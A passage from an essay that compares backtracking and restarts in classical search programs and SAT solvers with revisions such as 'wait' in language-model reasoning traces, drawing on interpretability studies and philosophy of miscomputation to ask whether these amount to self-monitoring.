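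After each conflict, the solver compares its prediction with the LBD of the clause it actually learned, and adjusts the weights in its formula to reduce the squared error. It restarts when

predicted LBD > μ + 3.08σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all the LBDs so far in the run. For a normal distribution, the right side marks about the 99.9th percentile, so the solver restarts when it expects an exceptionally poor clause by the standards of its own performance on this problem.

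On 1,411 problems from solver competitions, this policy solved 19 more than the fixed schedule that begins 1, 1, 2, and 20 fewer than the hand-written rule of a solver called Glucose. The Glucose rule also uses LBDs, comparing their short-term average with their long-term average. So a programmer's rule responded to the same sign of trouble and did slightly better. According to *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (2025), most solvers now use Glucose-style restarts. The paper describes using language models to look for new solver rules, so a solver's rules can also come from something other than a programmer or the solver's own experience.

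A newer policy learns from the results of the solver's own retreats. Li, Liu, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *A Reinforcement Learning based Reset Policy for CDCL SAT Solvers*, let the solver choose between an ordinary restart and a "reset", which also scrambles the scores that rank the variables. A reset sends the search to a more distant region, which helps on some problems and hurts on others. For each option, the solver keeps two numbers, α for successes and β for failures, and goes through these steps whenever a restart is due:

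1. It draws a random number for each option from a beta distribution, whose average is α/(α + β), and takes the option with the higher number.
2. It continues the search and measures how many clauses it learns per decision.
3. If this rate is above its running average, it counts the choice as a success, and otherwise as a failure.
4. It shrinks both of the option's numbers by a factor d, then adds 1 to α or β, so that recent results count for more.

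With d = 0.9 and both numbers starting at 1, one success gives α = 1.9 and β = 0.9, for an average of 0.68. If a failure follows, the average drops to 0.49. Four leading solvers did better with the policy than without it on competition problems and on a set of problems from bitcoin mining.

Solvers with fixed restart schedules don't meet Proust's account of metacognition because they never learn how reliable their cues are. These two solvers learn something similar. The reset policy also adapts within a single problem, whereas a reasoning model's parameters stay fixed while it writes. If a learned trigger made retreat count as self-monitoring, some solvers would have been monitoring themselves since 2018.

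The defender can answer that these solvers learned only part of their triggers, because a programmer chose the LBD as the quantity to predict and wrote the rule for comparing it with a threshold. That is true, but the question then becomes how much of the trigger was learned, and it isn't clear why the fraction should matter. Glucose's rule and the learned one respond to the same quantity, so they track the search in much the same way.

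A learned trigger can also detect trouble without helping. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) tested this on coding agents, which are language models that carry out programming tasks over many steps. Once a run had used 20,000 tokens, a learned score estimated how likely it was to succeed. The policy stopped runs that scored below the median and started again, with a limit of 75,000 tokens in total. It did better than stopping the same number of runs at random in two of the four settings, by up to 1.98 percentage points, but did worse in all four than letting every run continue. Low scores went mainly to hard tasks, where a fresh attempt was also likely to fail, so the trigger was detecting the difficulty of the task more than any fault in the particular attempt.

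### Language models that copy a search program

In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to imitate depth-first search on CountDown, a game like the 24 game except that the target varies. Each puzzle has 1,152 possible search paths. The researchers ran a depth-first program on 500,000 puzzles, of which it solved 57%, and recorded every position it visited, in order, as text. They then trained a model with 17 million parameters, tiny by current standards, to predict this text.

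The model learned when to retreat without being given a rule, but it learned from a program that had a hand-written one. On 200 new puzzles, it tended to reach many wrong end points on the same puzzles as the depth-first program, and it solved a similar set. Making the model larger, up to 144 million parameters, didn't improve its results, because it was already close to the limit set by its training data. A second model, trained only on correct solutions, needed fewer than ten attempts for most of the puzzles it solved.

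This is a rough, real version of the lucky-machine thought experiment. The program and the model backtrack in similar ways, although the program follows a written rule, the model follows a learned one, and their internal workings differ. It would be odd to say that the model monitors itself and the program doesn't, just because the model learned its behaviour by imitating the program. Qin and colleagues don't claim this. They write that people have a "meta-cognitive awareness that models lack", because a child who learns to correct mistakes in arithmetic understands that the aim is the right answer, while a model trained on traces of such corrections learns to make the mistakes as well.

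Their next experiment gives the defender better evidence. They continued training the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts. It then solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles, and its mistakes matched the depth-first program's less closely. So the defender should say that learning matters only when it is from one's own results. However, the reset policy also learns from the solver's own results.

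In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) separated the trigger from the rest of the search. In a standard backtracking program, one component proposes the next step and another tests whether the resulting position is valid. They wanted a language model to take over the test. Half of their CountDown training examples were correct solutions, and the other half consisted of a partial solution, a wrong next step and a special marker meaning "go back". The wrong steps led away from the solution, contained false arithmetic or used an unavailable number, in the ratio 1:2:2. The researchers excluded the wrong steps from the training objective, so the model learned to flag such steps without learning to produce them.

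When the trained model solves puzzles, an outer program samples several continuations, keeps those without the marker, and can take some of the flagged ones back a step to try again. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters solved 28.6% of puzzles with familiar targets when trained only on correct solutions, and 73.5% with the marker and 32 samples. Most of this gain didn't depend on going back, since discarding flagged continuations was enough to reach 70.7%. Sampling many times helps by itself, but with eight samples, using the marker solved 66.7% of puzzles, compared with 41.3% using a separately trained scoring model.

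This model has a learned trigger that responds to errors, and two-fifths of its training errors were false arithmetic like "17 × 4 = 58". But the researchers chose and constructed those errors. The model learned to flag wrong steps in general, and its training gave it no information about which mistakes it was prone to make. A learned error detector therefore need not be specific to the system's own errors, even when the system uses it on its own work.

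### What sets off a revision inside a model

Most reasoning models did not learn from search programs or from a special marker, so we need to look inside them to find their triggers. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it transforms layer by layer. Researchers can record these activations before the model revises its work, or add a chosen direction to them, called a steering vector, and see how the model behaves.

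Ward, Lin and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's activations that sets off revisions. They collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and had GPT-4o mark the sentences in which the model changed course. Then they fed the traces to Llama-3.1-8B, a base model (trained only to predict text). They recorded its activations in a five-token window that began twelve tokens before each revision, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. They used the difference between the average activations in these windows and a comparison average as the steering vector.

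When they added this vector to a reasoning model built from the same base model, the reasoning model wrote words like "Wait" and "But" much more often. Adding it to the base model did not have this effect, even though the vector came from the base model's own activations. A vector derived from the reasoning model had a very similar direction (cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means identical), and it didn't make the base model revise either. The vector doesn't work simply by raising the probability of "Wait" at the output. Random noise in the activations also produced a few more revisions, but the increase was much smaller than with the vector.

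Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents some concept that precedes revision, and that only the reasoning model has learned to act on it. They don't know what the concept is. They tested whether it was uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive.

This complicates the best argument that origin matters, which is that training for correct answers shapes the trigger around the model's own errors. The base model acquired this signal by predicting text that people and other programs had written, before it did any reasoning of the relevant kind. The reasoning model derived from it then learned from R1's traces, not from rewards for its own answers. If the signal tracks errors at all, it may have begun as a way of predicting where *writers* change course. A model could still use it on its own text, much as a proofreader who trained on other people's manuscripts can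 check her own.

There may also be no single trigger. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied the same reasoning model with a tool called a crosscoder, which breaks down the activations of two related models into a shared list of features. It found 32,768 of them. To find those that matter for "wait", the researchers estimated how much the word's probability would fall if they switched off each feature just before it:

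mⱼ = P(wait) − P(wait | feature j set to zero)

A positive mⱼ means that the feature promotes the word, and a negative mⱼ means that the feature suppresses it. The researchers examined the 50 strongest features of each kind. The promoting features were mostly active where the model revised or checked its work, but amplifying them often just produced "wait wait wait", so some of them may do little more than produce the word. The suppressing features had more varied effects. Amplifying one made the model return to its initial approach, and amplifying another made it write "I don't know" repeatedly. When the researchers reversed a feature for wrapping up, the model double-checked its answer.

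These demonstrations all used one problem, finding three primes that add up to 100. In a larger test on 100 mathematics problems, amplifying any of four features made the answers at least a fifth longer. Accuracy stayed near its starting 81% for three of them and fell to 61% for the fourth. So the features influence how the model reasons, but the study did not test whether they respond to errors.

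Models can also change course without writing anything. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its activations through the same block of layers repeatedly before it answers. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, so an observer can read the answer it would give after each one. Cui and Ye ran it for 30 passes on each of 260 multiple-choice questions. They counted a change of course if one option led for at least three passes in a row, another later did the same, and that second option was the final answer.

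This happened in 32% of cases. When asked what starfish are, given that they aren't fish, the model first favoured "fish" and then switched to "echinoderm". In 72% of the switches, the model had abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a 25% chance rate, but every abandoned answer was one of the three wrong options, so a third is a fairer baseline. The 72% figure is well above both.

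Accuracy was 34% higher in cases with a switch than in those without. Cui and Ye conclude that switching makes the model more accurate, but they compared different cases and didn't prevent any switches. The questions that produce a switch may be ones where the model knows the answer but is first drawn to an obvious wrong option. Only 52% of the switches ended on the correct answer. Cui and Ye describe the model as noticing that it was wrong, but it might have no test for error. If evidence builds up quickly for the shallow option and slowly for the right one, the right option can overtake the shallow one without the model registering a mistake.

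### Where the word "wait" comes from

The model may have picked up "Wait" from text that somebody wrote, even if nobody wrote a rule for it. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word through the training of 120 models by counting how often each wrote it on a standard set of mathematics problems. They treated a model as lacking the word if it appeared less than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens.

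| How the model was trained | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| reinforcement learning on a base model that lacks it | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| training on reasoning traces, from a base that lacks it | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| further training of a base that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| reinforcement learning on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

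The first row covers models trained like R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. Their accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and all but one improved with little or no use of "wait". One went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote "wait" only four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other openers, such as "hmm" or "hold on", did not replace it. The exception used "wait" 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly for real corrections, and its base model may already have been trained on reasoning traces.

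The Allen Institute for AI released versions of its open model OLMo-3 from every stage of training, so we can see when it began to write "wait" often. After ordinary training on text, it wrote the word at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. A later stage, with data that included reasoning traces, raised this to 4.03. Reinforcement learning then raised it from about 5 to 12.7, increasing a habit the model had picked up from its training data. These figures show the stage at which the change happened, but they can't link it to particular texts. They fit the earlier finding that the model behind R1-Zero wrote self-reflective phrases before its reinforcement learning began.

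Rewards can also remove the habit. Kou and colleagues trained a small model on 512 correct solutions whose sentences began with "Wait", after which it used the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After they applied reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the model did not use the word once in three million tokens. A second run with a much higher length limit gave almost the same result, which suggests that the model did not drop the word just to save space. This had been a possible explanation because many of its answers had been too long to finish and had earned no reward.

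Reinforcement learning may still teach models to revise, since the study only counted uses of "Wait" and a model can correct itself without that word. But the findings weaken the idea that models discover "Wait" on their own. Most models that write it got it from text produced by people or other models, and whether rewards then strengthened it depended on details of the training.

### Testing "wait" as an alarm

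Kou and colleagues also tested when OLMo-3 writes "wait". For each problem, they prepared a series of correct steps and a copy with one arithmetic error added. They had the model continue both and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. This measures how likely the model is to write "wait" after an error and after correct steps, and a trigger's quality depends on both probabilities.

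| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| "wait" follows an error | 47.1% | 73.7% |
| "wait" follows correct steps | 19.9% | 25.4% |
| sensitivity, d′ | 0.77 | 1.29 |
| criterion, c | 0.46 | 0.01 |

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well someone can tell two situations apart from how readily they raise the alarm. Imagine that each text produces some amount of suspicion in the model, more on average if it contains an error, and that the model writes "wait" when the suspicion passes a threshold. If suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both cases, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

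d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a proportion p of the curve below it. The final model has a hit rate of 73.7% and a false-alarm rate of 25.4%, so

d′ = z(0.737) − z(0.254) = 0.63 − (−0.66) = 1.29

A d′ of 0 would mean that "wait" carried no information about errors. With a d′ of 1.29, someone who could see only the amount of suspicion would pick the faulty text from a pair about 82% of the time, compared with 71% before reinforcement learning.

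The criterion gives the position of the threshold. It is

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] = −½ (0.63 − 0.66) ≈ 0.01

A threshold of zero is neutral, and a higher one means that the model needs stronger signs of an error before it writes the word. The fall from 0.46 to 0.01 shows that the final model writes it more readily, but that alone can't explain its better hit rate. If only the threshold had changed, the model would have caught about 65% of the errors and raised false alarms after 35% of the correct texts. The final model caught more errors and raised fewer false alarms than that.

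This surprised the researchers, who had predicted that the word would lose its connection with errors. Reinforcement learning gives the same credit to every token in a successful trace, so they expected it to reward "wait" for leading to a useful recheck, whether or not there was an error to find. Some of the model's later uses do look unrelated to errors. On one problem, the base model wrote "wait" 10 times, in phrases such as "Wait, is that correct?" The final model wrote it 36 times, including "Wait, 2 is 2/1." On average, however, "wait" became more informative about errors.

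The result counts against the most dismissive view of "Wait", that the model writes it only because it often follows a worked sum, since both versions of each text contain the same sums apart from the error. The result also meets the minimum condition for even thin self-monitoring, which is that revisions are more likely after a wrong step than after a right one with similar wording.

The probability that a "wait" follows an error depends on how common errors are. The word is 2.9 times as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one. If half of all steps were wrong, 74% of the steps followed by "wait" would be wrong. If one step in twenty were wrong, only 13% would be.

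The pattern also varies between models. When Kou and colleagues counted any revision marker, including "hmm" and "actually", OLMo-3's d′ rose from 0.57 to 1.09. It rose from 0.82 to 1.02 in a version of OLMo-3 trained on reasoning traces before reinforcement learning, and fell from 0.97 to 0.86 in a larger one. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the test covers only arithmetic errors.

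It is less clear whether writing "Wait" affects what the model does next. The researchers inserted "Wait" after correct steps and compared this with inserting "Next". Another language model, used as a judge, labeled the final OLMo-3 as revising the correct step in 20.8% of cases after "Wait" and 5.5% after "Next". However, the judge detected only about a quarter of the revisions that human experts identified in a sample, and the researchers' alternative measure failed its own check, so they treat the experiment as inconclusive. The judge's labels were also misleading about training. In one set of sentences, they showed revisions becoming half as common during reinforcement learning, while human labels showed an increase from 1.3% to 15.9%.

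### How the solver's test for conflict compares

A correctly written clause-learning solver detects every conflict, meaning a clause with no entry left that could be true, and never reports a conflict when there isn't one. Its hit rate is 100% and its false-alarm rate is zero, so d′ is infinite. The solver has no threshold to set because it doesn't have to judge from uncertain evidence whether a conflict exists.

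The test is perfect only at detecting whether a clause has failed. If the earlier formula also included the clauses x₃ ∨ x₇ and x₃ ∨ ¬x₇, no solution would be possible once the solver made x₁ true, but no clause would have failed yet, so the test would detect nothing. As a test for dead ends, it gives no false alarms but detects many dead ends late.

A trigger written by a programmer can be fallible, just as a learned one can. For example, a fixed limit on backtracks can make a solver abandon a region that contains a solution. Both kinds of trigger are fallible because they rely on indirect signs of trouble, so fallibility doesn't make a system with a learned trigger more like a person than one with a written trigger.

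Fallibility would not count against self-monitoring either, since people also miss their own errors and sometimes doubt correct answers. The harder problem for the defender is that OLMo-3's alarm may respond only to the text. The researchers had inserted the errors, so the model could detect them by reading, without any information about how it had produced a step. A programmer could write a simple checker, with no learning involved, that recomputes every sum in a text and prints "Wait" when a figure is wrong. It would easily beat OLMo-3 on these arithmetic errors.

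## Whether reaching a dead end is the same as making a mistake

A program that recomputes sums and prints "Wait" when one is wrong is finding false statements. The four queens program finds only that it can't continue from a position it was trying out. The parity argument treats the two as the same sort of behaviour, and a defender of reasoning models can object that reaching a dead end isn't the same as making a mistake.

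Someone doing a jigsaw tries a piece in a gap, sees that it doesn't fit and puts it back. She hasn't made a mistake, because trying pieces is how people do jigsaws. If she had first said that the piece belonged there, she would have been wrong, even though she would have done the same things with the piece.

When the four queens program puts a queen in column 3 of the second row, the placement only has to satisfy the constraint with the queen above, which it does. It doesn't have to lead to a solution. The program removes four queens during its run, and none of these removals corrects an error. The line "17 × 4 = 58", in contrast, is an error, because the product is 68. If that difference bears on self-monitoring, the third premise of the parity argument is false for at least some revisions.

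### Turing's two kinds of error

The mathematician Alan Turing drew a similar distinction when he discussed the claim that machines cannot make mistakes. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) separates "errors of functioning" from "errors of conclusion". An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from its design. A machine makes an error of conclusion when it types a false proposition, which is possible only if someone attaches a meaning to its output. This can happen without a fault, as with a machine that does nothing but type "0 = 1", or one that generalises from evidence by a sensible method and sometimes reaches a false result.

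A dead end is neither kind of error, since nothing has broken and the program has output nothing false. The model's "58" is an error of conclusion. The computer multiplied the model's parameters correctly, and the sampling procedure followed its rules, even if it picked an unlikely token. If the model gave 68 a probability of 95% and 58 a probability of 2%, about one run in fifty would still contain the wrong figure.

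Search programs can commit errors of conclusion too. When the four queens program prints 2, 4, 1, 3, we read this as a claim that these squares solve the puzzle. A clause-learning solver makes claims even during the search, because the learned clause ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₄ means that x₁ and x₄ are never both true in a solution. So the defender can't say that search programs never assert anything, only that the provisional choices they undo when they backtrack are not assertions.

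### Who makes a program's mistakes

Philosophers of computing disagree about whether a computer can make a mistake or only its designers can. Fresco and Primiero (2013), in *Miscomputation*, classify the ways computation can go wrong and argue that malfunction in the usual sense is only one of them. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, summarise the scheme, which includes misunderstandings between the people who specify and build a system, poor implementations of a design, slips in the code and hardware faults.

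In *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, Dewhurst (2020) argues that neither programming mistakes nor hardware faults are errors in the computation itself. If the program is wrong, the programmer made the mistake and the computer followed its instructions. Hardware faults are harder to dismiss. For example, a component that should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1 might change physically so that it outputs 1 when either input is 1. Dewhurst accepts that the component is malfunctioning, but holds that it now correctly computes a different function. In *How to Explain Miscomputation*, Tucker (2018) takes the opposing view that a system miscomputes when it computes in a way it shouldn't, and that what it should compute depends partly on facts outside the system.

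The defender of reasoning models doesn't need to settle this. Even if Dewhurst is right and the model hasn't miscomputed, "17 × 4 = 58" is still false, which is all Turing's error of conclusion requires. (Buda and colleagues equate errors of conclusion with failures of design, but in Turing's example of generalising from evidence, the method works as its designer intended.) However, the line's falsehood depends on the meaning readers give it, so calling it a mistake doesn't show that anything inside the model treats it as one.

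For systems that learn from data, Buda and colleagues add two kinds of error. A prediction error is an output that doesn't match the truth. These errors are inevitable because a learned system only approximates the function its designers want. A justification error is a correct output reached for a bad reason. For example, one image classifier learned to distinguish wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

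### A program that is wrong and never retreats

Suppose that the programmer of the four queens program forgets about diagonals, so that it tests only whether cᵢ ≠ cⱼ.

| Row | Tests | Queen placed in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | column 1 passes | column 1 |
| 2 | column 1 fails, 2 passes | column 2 |
| 3 | columns 1 and 2 fail, 3 passes | column 3 |
| 4 | columns 1, 2 and 3 fail, 4 passes | column 4 |

After ten tests, the program reports success with all four queens on the same diagonal, where every pair conflicts. It never retreated before making this mistake. The correct program makes no mistakes, even though it retreats four times.

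More backtracking would not have helped. If the test were too strict instead, and also ruled out queens a knight's move apart, it would reject both of the puzzle's solutions. The program would back out of every position and wrongly report that there is no solution. Neither program can detect its mistake, because the fault is in its test and it has no other standard to apply.

Suppose a separate checker that checks all the rules examines every board reported by the program without the diagonal test, and makes the program continue searching if the board is wrong. The program works through the arrangements with one queen per column, in order. The checker rejects the first ten and accepts the eleventh, 2, 4, 1, 3. Together, the two programs have recovered from ten mistakes. But the faulty program handled each rejection as another dead end, and its test has not improved. Ten rejections in a row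 were good evidence that the test was faulty, but neither program used that evidence.

The fault could also go undetected. If the program tried the columns in the order 2, 4, 1, 3, the first board it reported would be a correct solution, and the checker would accept it. This would be what Buda and colleagues call a justification error. Catching wrong results is therefore not enough to monitor one's own fallibility. That also takes information about how reliable one's steps are, since unreliable steps can still produce a correct result.

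### Searching on the assumption that a heuristic errs

Turing thought that a machine could be "its own subject matter", for instance by observing the results of its behaviour and modifying its programs in response. Several kinds of classical program (programs that people write by hand, not networks that learn from data) allow for error in their own workings. But often the designer knows about the errors, while the program follows a procedure that takes them into account.

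Limited discrepancy search is a good example. Many search programs use a heuristic, a rule of thumb that puts the more promising option first. Harvey and Ginsberg (1995), in *Limited Discrepancy Search*, consider heuristics that usually lead straight to a solution, and ask what a program should do when one doesn't. They suspect that the heuristic has typically made only one or two wrong turns. Plain backtracking copes badly with an early wrong turn, because it exhausts everything below that choice before it reconsiders it. Their method works as follows:

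1. Follow the heuristic at every choice.
2. If this fails, try every path that departs from the heuristic at most once. (Harvey and Ginsberg call a departure a discrepancy.)
3. Then allow two departures, then three, until the program finds a solution or has searched everything.

Take a problem with ten two-way choices, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, of which only one reaches the goal. Suppose that at each choice along that path, the heuristic prefers the right option with probability 0.9, independently of the others. Then

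P(no wrong turns) = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.349

P(exactly one wrong turn) = 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.387

One path has no departures and ten have exactly one. These 11 paths are about 1% of the total but contain the goal with probability 0.736, compared with 0.53 for the first 11 paths of a depth-first search, which vary only the last four choices. Adding the 45 paths with two departures raises the probability from 0.736 to 0.93.

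Harvey and Ginsberg also call a choice a "mistake" if it leads from a position with a solution below it to one with none. This blurs the contrast between dead ends and mistakes. Using a heuristic to rank one option above another is in effect predicting that the first is better, and the prediction can be wrong even if the choice is provisional. The four queens program tries the columns from left to right, which involves no such prediction.

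Limited discrepancy search doesn't track how often its heuristic is wrong. As it runs, it stores only its position and how many more times it may depart from the heuristic. The reliability of 0.9 is an assumption in the mathematical analysis, and the program would try the paths in the same order if the heuristic were right 99% of the time or half the time. Walsh (1997), in *Depth-Bounded Discrepancy Search*, builds in a more specific assumption, that heuristics are more likely to be wrong near the top of the tree, but this too is the designer's knowledge rather than something the program tracks.

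A program could acquire such knowledge from its own record. Harvey and Ginsberg point out that if the heuristic alone solves a share s of training problems, each with d choices, then its reliability per choice is

p = s^(1/d)

With s = 0.75 and d = 10, p is about 0.97. The researchers would make this calculation, but if the program made it and adjusted its search to the result, it would have an estimate of its own reliability.

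### Predicting that a search is lost

Some solvers do use estimates about themselves. In *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems*, Horvitz, Ruan and colleagues (2001) had solvers complete partly filled Latin squares, grids in which each symbol must occur once in every row and column. One solver, which made some of its choices at random, ran 5,000 times on the same 34 × 34 puzzle with 380 empty cells. The researchers recorded 18 features at each of the first 1,000 choice points, including the depth of the search and how evenly the empty cells were spread. They used 4,000 of the runs to train a model that predicts whether a run will take longer than the median.

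On the other 1,000 runs, the model was right 96.3% of the time, compared with 48.9% for predictions from the overall frequencies alone. That puzzle was unusually favourable. On ten more puzzles, each with its own model, average accuracy was 81.2%, and a single model for many different puzzles was right 71.5% of the time.

The solver can use such predictions to decide when to restart. The simplest version applies van Beek's condition for restarting, but uses the solver's behavior so far as well as its running time. Horvitz and colleagues calculated that a policy using their predictions would need 27,000 steps on average to solve the first puzzle, compared with 38,000 for the best fixed limit.

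People watching a solver can sometimes see that it is searching the wrong region. Kautz, Horvitz and colleagues (2002), in *Dynamic Restart Policies*, ask whether a program can detect this in its own search. Their best policy made its prediction after only ten choice points. On four sets of problems, it needed about 20% to 50% fewer choice points than the best fixed limit. Observing each run for longer made the predictions more accurate, but the gain didn't justify the extra steps spent on runs that the solver would abandon.

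In this case the program itself holds the relevant information. The researchers trained the predictive model in advance, but its output depends on the current run and changes what the solver does. However, the model predicts speed, and a run can be slow without containing a false step. The model would also predict a fast run for the four queens program that wrongly omits the diagonal test, since that program always finishes in ten tests.

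The model's predictions can also be wrong, and Kautz and colleagues allowed for this when they calculated the restart limits. They sorted their training runs by the model's predictions and measured how long the runs in each group had actually taken, so the limits based on these figures reflect the model's misclassifications. The solver applies the limits without estimating how often the model is wrong.

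### Checking answers and logged proofs

Mistakes in complex programs can go unnoticed for a long time. *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, gives an example from the software library LEDA. A program for testing whether a network can be drawn without crossing lines contained an error that people discovered only after years of intensive use.

*An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes a remedy, which is to have an algorithm return each answer with a certificate, evidence that this particular answer is correct. A user or a separate program can then check the certificate. This is useful because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A solution to four queens needs no further certificate, because anyone can check that none of the six pairs of queens attack each other.

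Certifying that a problem has no solution is harder. SAT solvers do this by proof logging, writing each learned clause to a file during the search. A checker can test a clause by assuming it is false and performing unit propagation. To test ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₄ from the earlier example, it sets x₁ and x₄ to true. Clause B (¬x₄ ∨ x₅) forces x₅ to be true, and clause C (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅) then fails. This contradiction shows that the learned clause is correct.

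Now suppose a bug makes the solver lose half of the clause and record only ¬x₄. The checker sets x₄ to true, clause B forces x₅ to be true, and clause C forces x₁ to be false. No clause fails, so the checker rejects the entry. The rejection is correct because the formula has solutions in which x₄ is true. The solver's entry was false, so the checker caught a mistake in the full sense.

But the solver never reads the log it writes, and would search the same way if nobody ran the checker. The people who decided to keep a log are the ones who distrust the solver. The checker doesn't represent the solver as fallible either, since it only tests whether one clause follows from others and would treat a log from any other source the same way. If a larger program ran both and switched to a different solver after a rejection, it would at least be responding to its own mistakes. If it also counted each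 solver's rejections and used that solver less as the count rose, it would be tracking how reliable its own parts are.

### Programs that find fault with their own knowledge

A plan can fail when a robot carries it out, even if the planner found no dead end. While planning, the robot that has to deliver a parcel first tries "enter the office" and then withdraws that step. Withdrawing it doesn't correct a mistake. The plan the robot then carries out includes predictions, such as that the parcel will be in its gripper after "pick up the parcel". An execution monitor compares each prediction with the robot's sensor readings and calls for a new plan if a relevant prediction is false.

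An empty gripper shows that the robot's prediction was wrong. The cause might be a slippery parcel, a broken sensor or a poor description of the action in the planner, and a basic monitor doesn't distinguish between them. Only the designer has allowed for the possibility that the program's model of its own actions is faulty. The program registers the failed prediction but will make the same one next time with the same confidence.

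Other programs keep a record of their reasoning and use it to find out what went wrong. In *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025) review 36 systems that store records of their own processing, often to diagnose errors or repair themselves. They count a cognitive system as metacognitive if it uses a model of itself to interact with itself, and the model can be as simple as a few statistics about the system's behaviour.

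Meta-AQUA, the story-understanding program that Cox and Raja use as an example, goes beyond statistics. Michael Cox and Ashwin Ram developed it in the 1990s. In its best-known example, it reads about a police dog that barks at a passenger's luggage in an airport. According to the program's knowledge, dogs bark at living things that threaten them, so barking at a suitcase is odd. Meta-AQUA explains it by supposing that the dog felt threatened. The story then reveals that the dog had detected drugs, and the program responds as follows:

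1. It compares its explanation with the one in the story and registers that its own was wrong.
2. It retrieves the record of how it reached that explanation.
3. It matches the record against stored patterns of failed reasoning, such as a gap in its knowledge or a rule that is too narrow.
4. It sets itself goals for learning. In this case, it has to extend the things dogs bark at to include objects, and to add detecting drugs as a reason for barking.

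Meta-AQUA had adopted its explanation, so this was a mistake, not an abandoned trial. The program also traced the mistake to a defect in its own knowledge. It therefore represents its own fallibility, though only in ways its designers anticipated. It could not correctly diagnose a failure that matched none of its stored patterns, or one for which the patterns were wrong.

The metacognitive loop, which Michael Anderson, Tim Oates, Donald Perlis and others developed in the 2000s, depends less on recognising particular failures. A program with this loop has expectations about its own performance. It detects when something violates them, assesses what kind of problem this might be, and responds accordingly. In one experiment, a program learned by trial and error to collect rewards on a grid, and the researchers then changed the rewards. A standard learner kept acting on its outdated estimates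 for a long time. A program with the loop detected that its rewards were lower than expected, and could explore more or discard what it had learned and start again.

A loop of this kind could have helped the four queens program with the missing diagonal test. The loop would predict that the checker will accept most of the boards the program reports. After several rejections in a row, the program itself would contain evidence that its test is unreliable, and not just that the latest arrangement of queens is wrong.

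### Abandoned trials in reasoning traces

A sceptic can accept the distinction between dead ends and mistakes but still argue that many revisions in reasoning traces are abandoned trials. In the 24 game, a model might write that 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 is 19, not 24, and move on to another combination. It has reached a dead end and described it in English, without writing anything false.

The revisions discussed in earlier sections include both kinds.

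| Revision | What the model had written before | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| the invented trace changes 58 to 68 | a false product | corrected mistake |
| Qwen3-8B decides that −16 should be −17 | a false expansion | corrected mistake |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives up on 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 | a true sum that misses the target | abandoned trial |
| R1-Zero returns to the original equation after its "aha moment" | correct algebra, in the printed lines | abandoned trial |

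We can count a revision as correcting a mistake if the model had put the earlier step forward as true and the step was false. The first condition is needed because a proof by contradiction deliberately supposes something false and withdraws it as part of the proof. The word "wait" doesn't settle which kind of revision follows, since a model can use it both when correcting a mistake and when backing out of a dead end.

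Some cases fall in between. In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) gave language models evidence about cyberattacks in batches, over four to six turns, and asked them to name the culprit after each batch. The models rarely changed their first answer as more evidence arrived. If a model does change its answer, the first one may have been false but still the best conclusion from the evidence at the time, like the false results of Turing's generalising machine. The model is then responding to new evidence, not correcting a step in its reasoning. The choice of a method can also be ambiguous, because a model may be proposing a trial ("let's try factoring") or claiming that the method will work ("factoring will work here").

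The two kinds of revision should also have different effects on the rest of the trace. When the model corrects 58 to 68, it also has to replace the total of 398, which depended on the wrong product. When it gives up on 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, the result of 19 is still true and can be used later. If a model repairs everything that depended on a false line, it is treating that line as a mistake in at least one practical respect, as a truth maintenance system does.

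Studies that count revisions usually don't separate abandoned trials from corrected mistakes. For example, the clusters of revisions that Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found late in wrong traces could be mostly abandoned trials. The parity argument applies fully to these, because a model that drops one combination of numbers for another is doing what a search program does.

### What a system has to monitor

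The comparison with backtracking fails for corrected mistakes, but the sceptic can compare the model with other classical software, such as a proof checker. A model that corrects "17 × 4 = 58" by redoing the multiplication is testing a statement, as a proof checker does when it rejects a faulty clause. Neither needs information about how reliable the statement's author is. Testing whether a statement is true does not count as self-monitoring merely because the tester produced the statement, so the parity argument works as well with the proof checker as with the sudoku solver.

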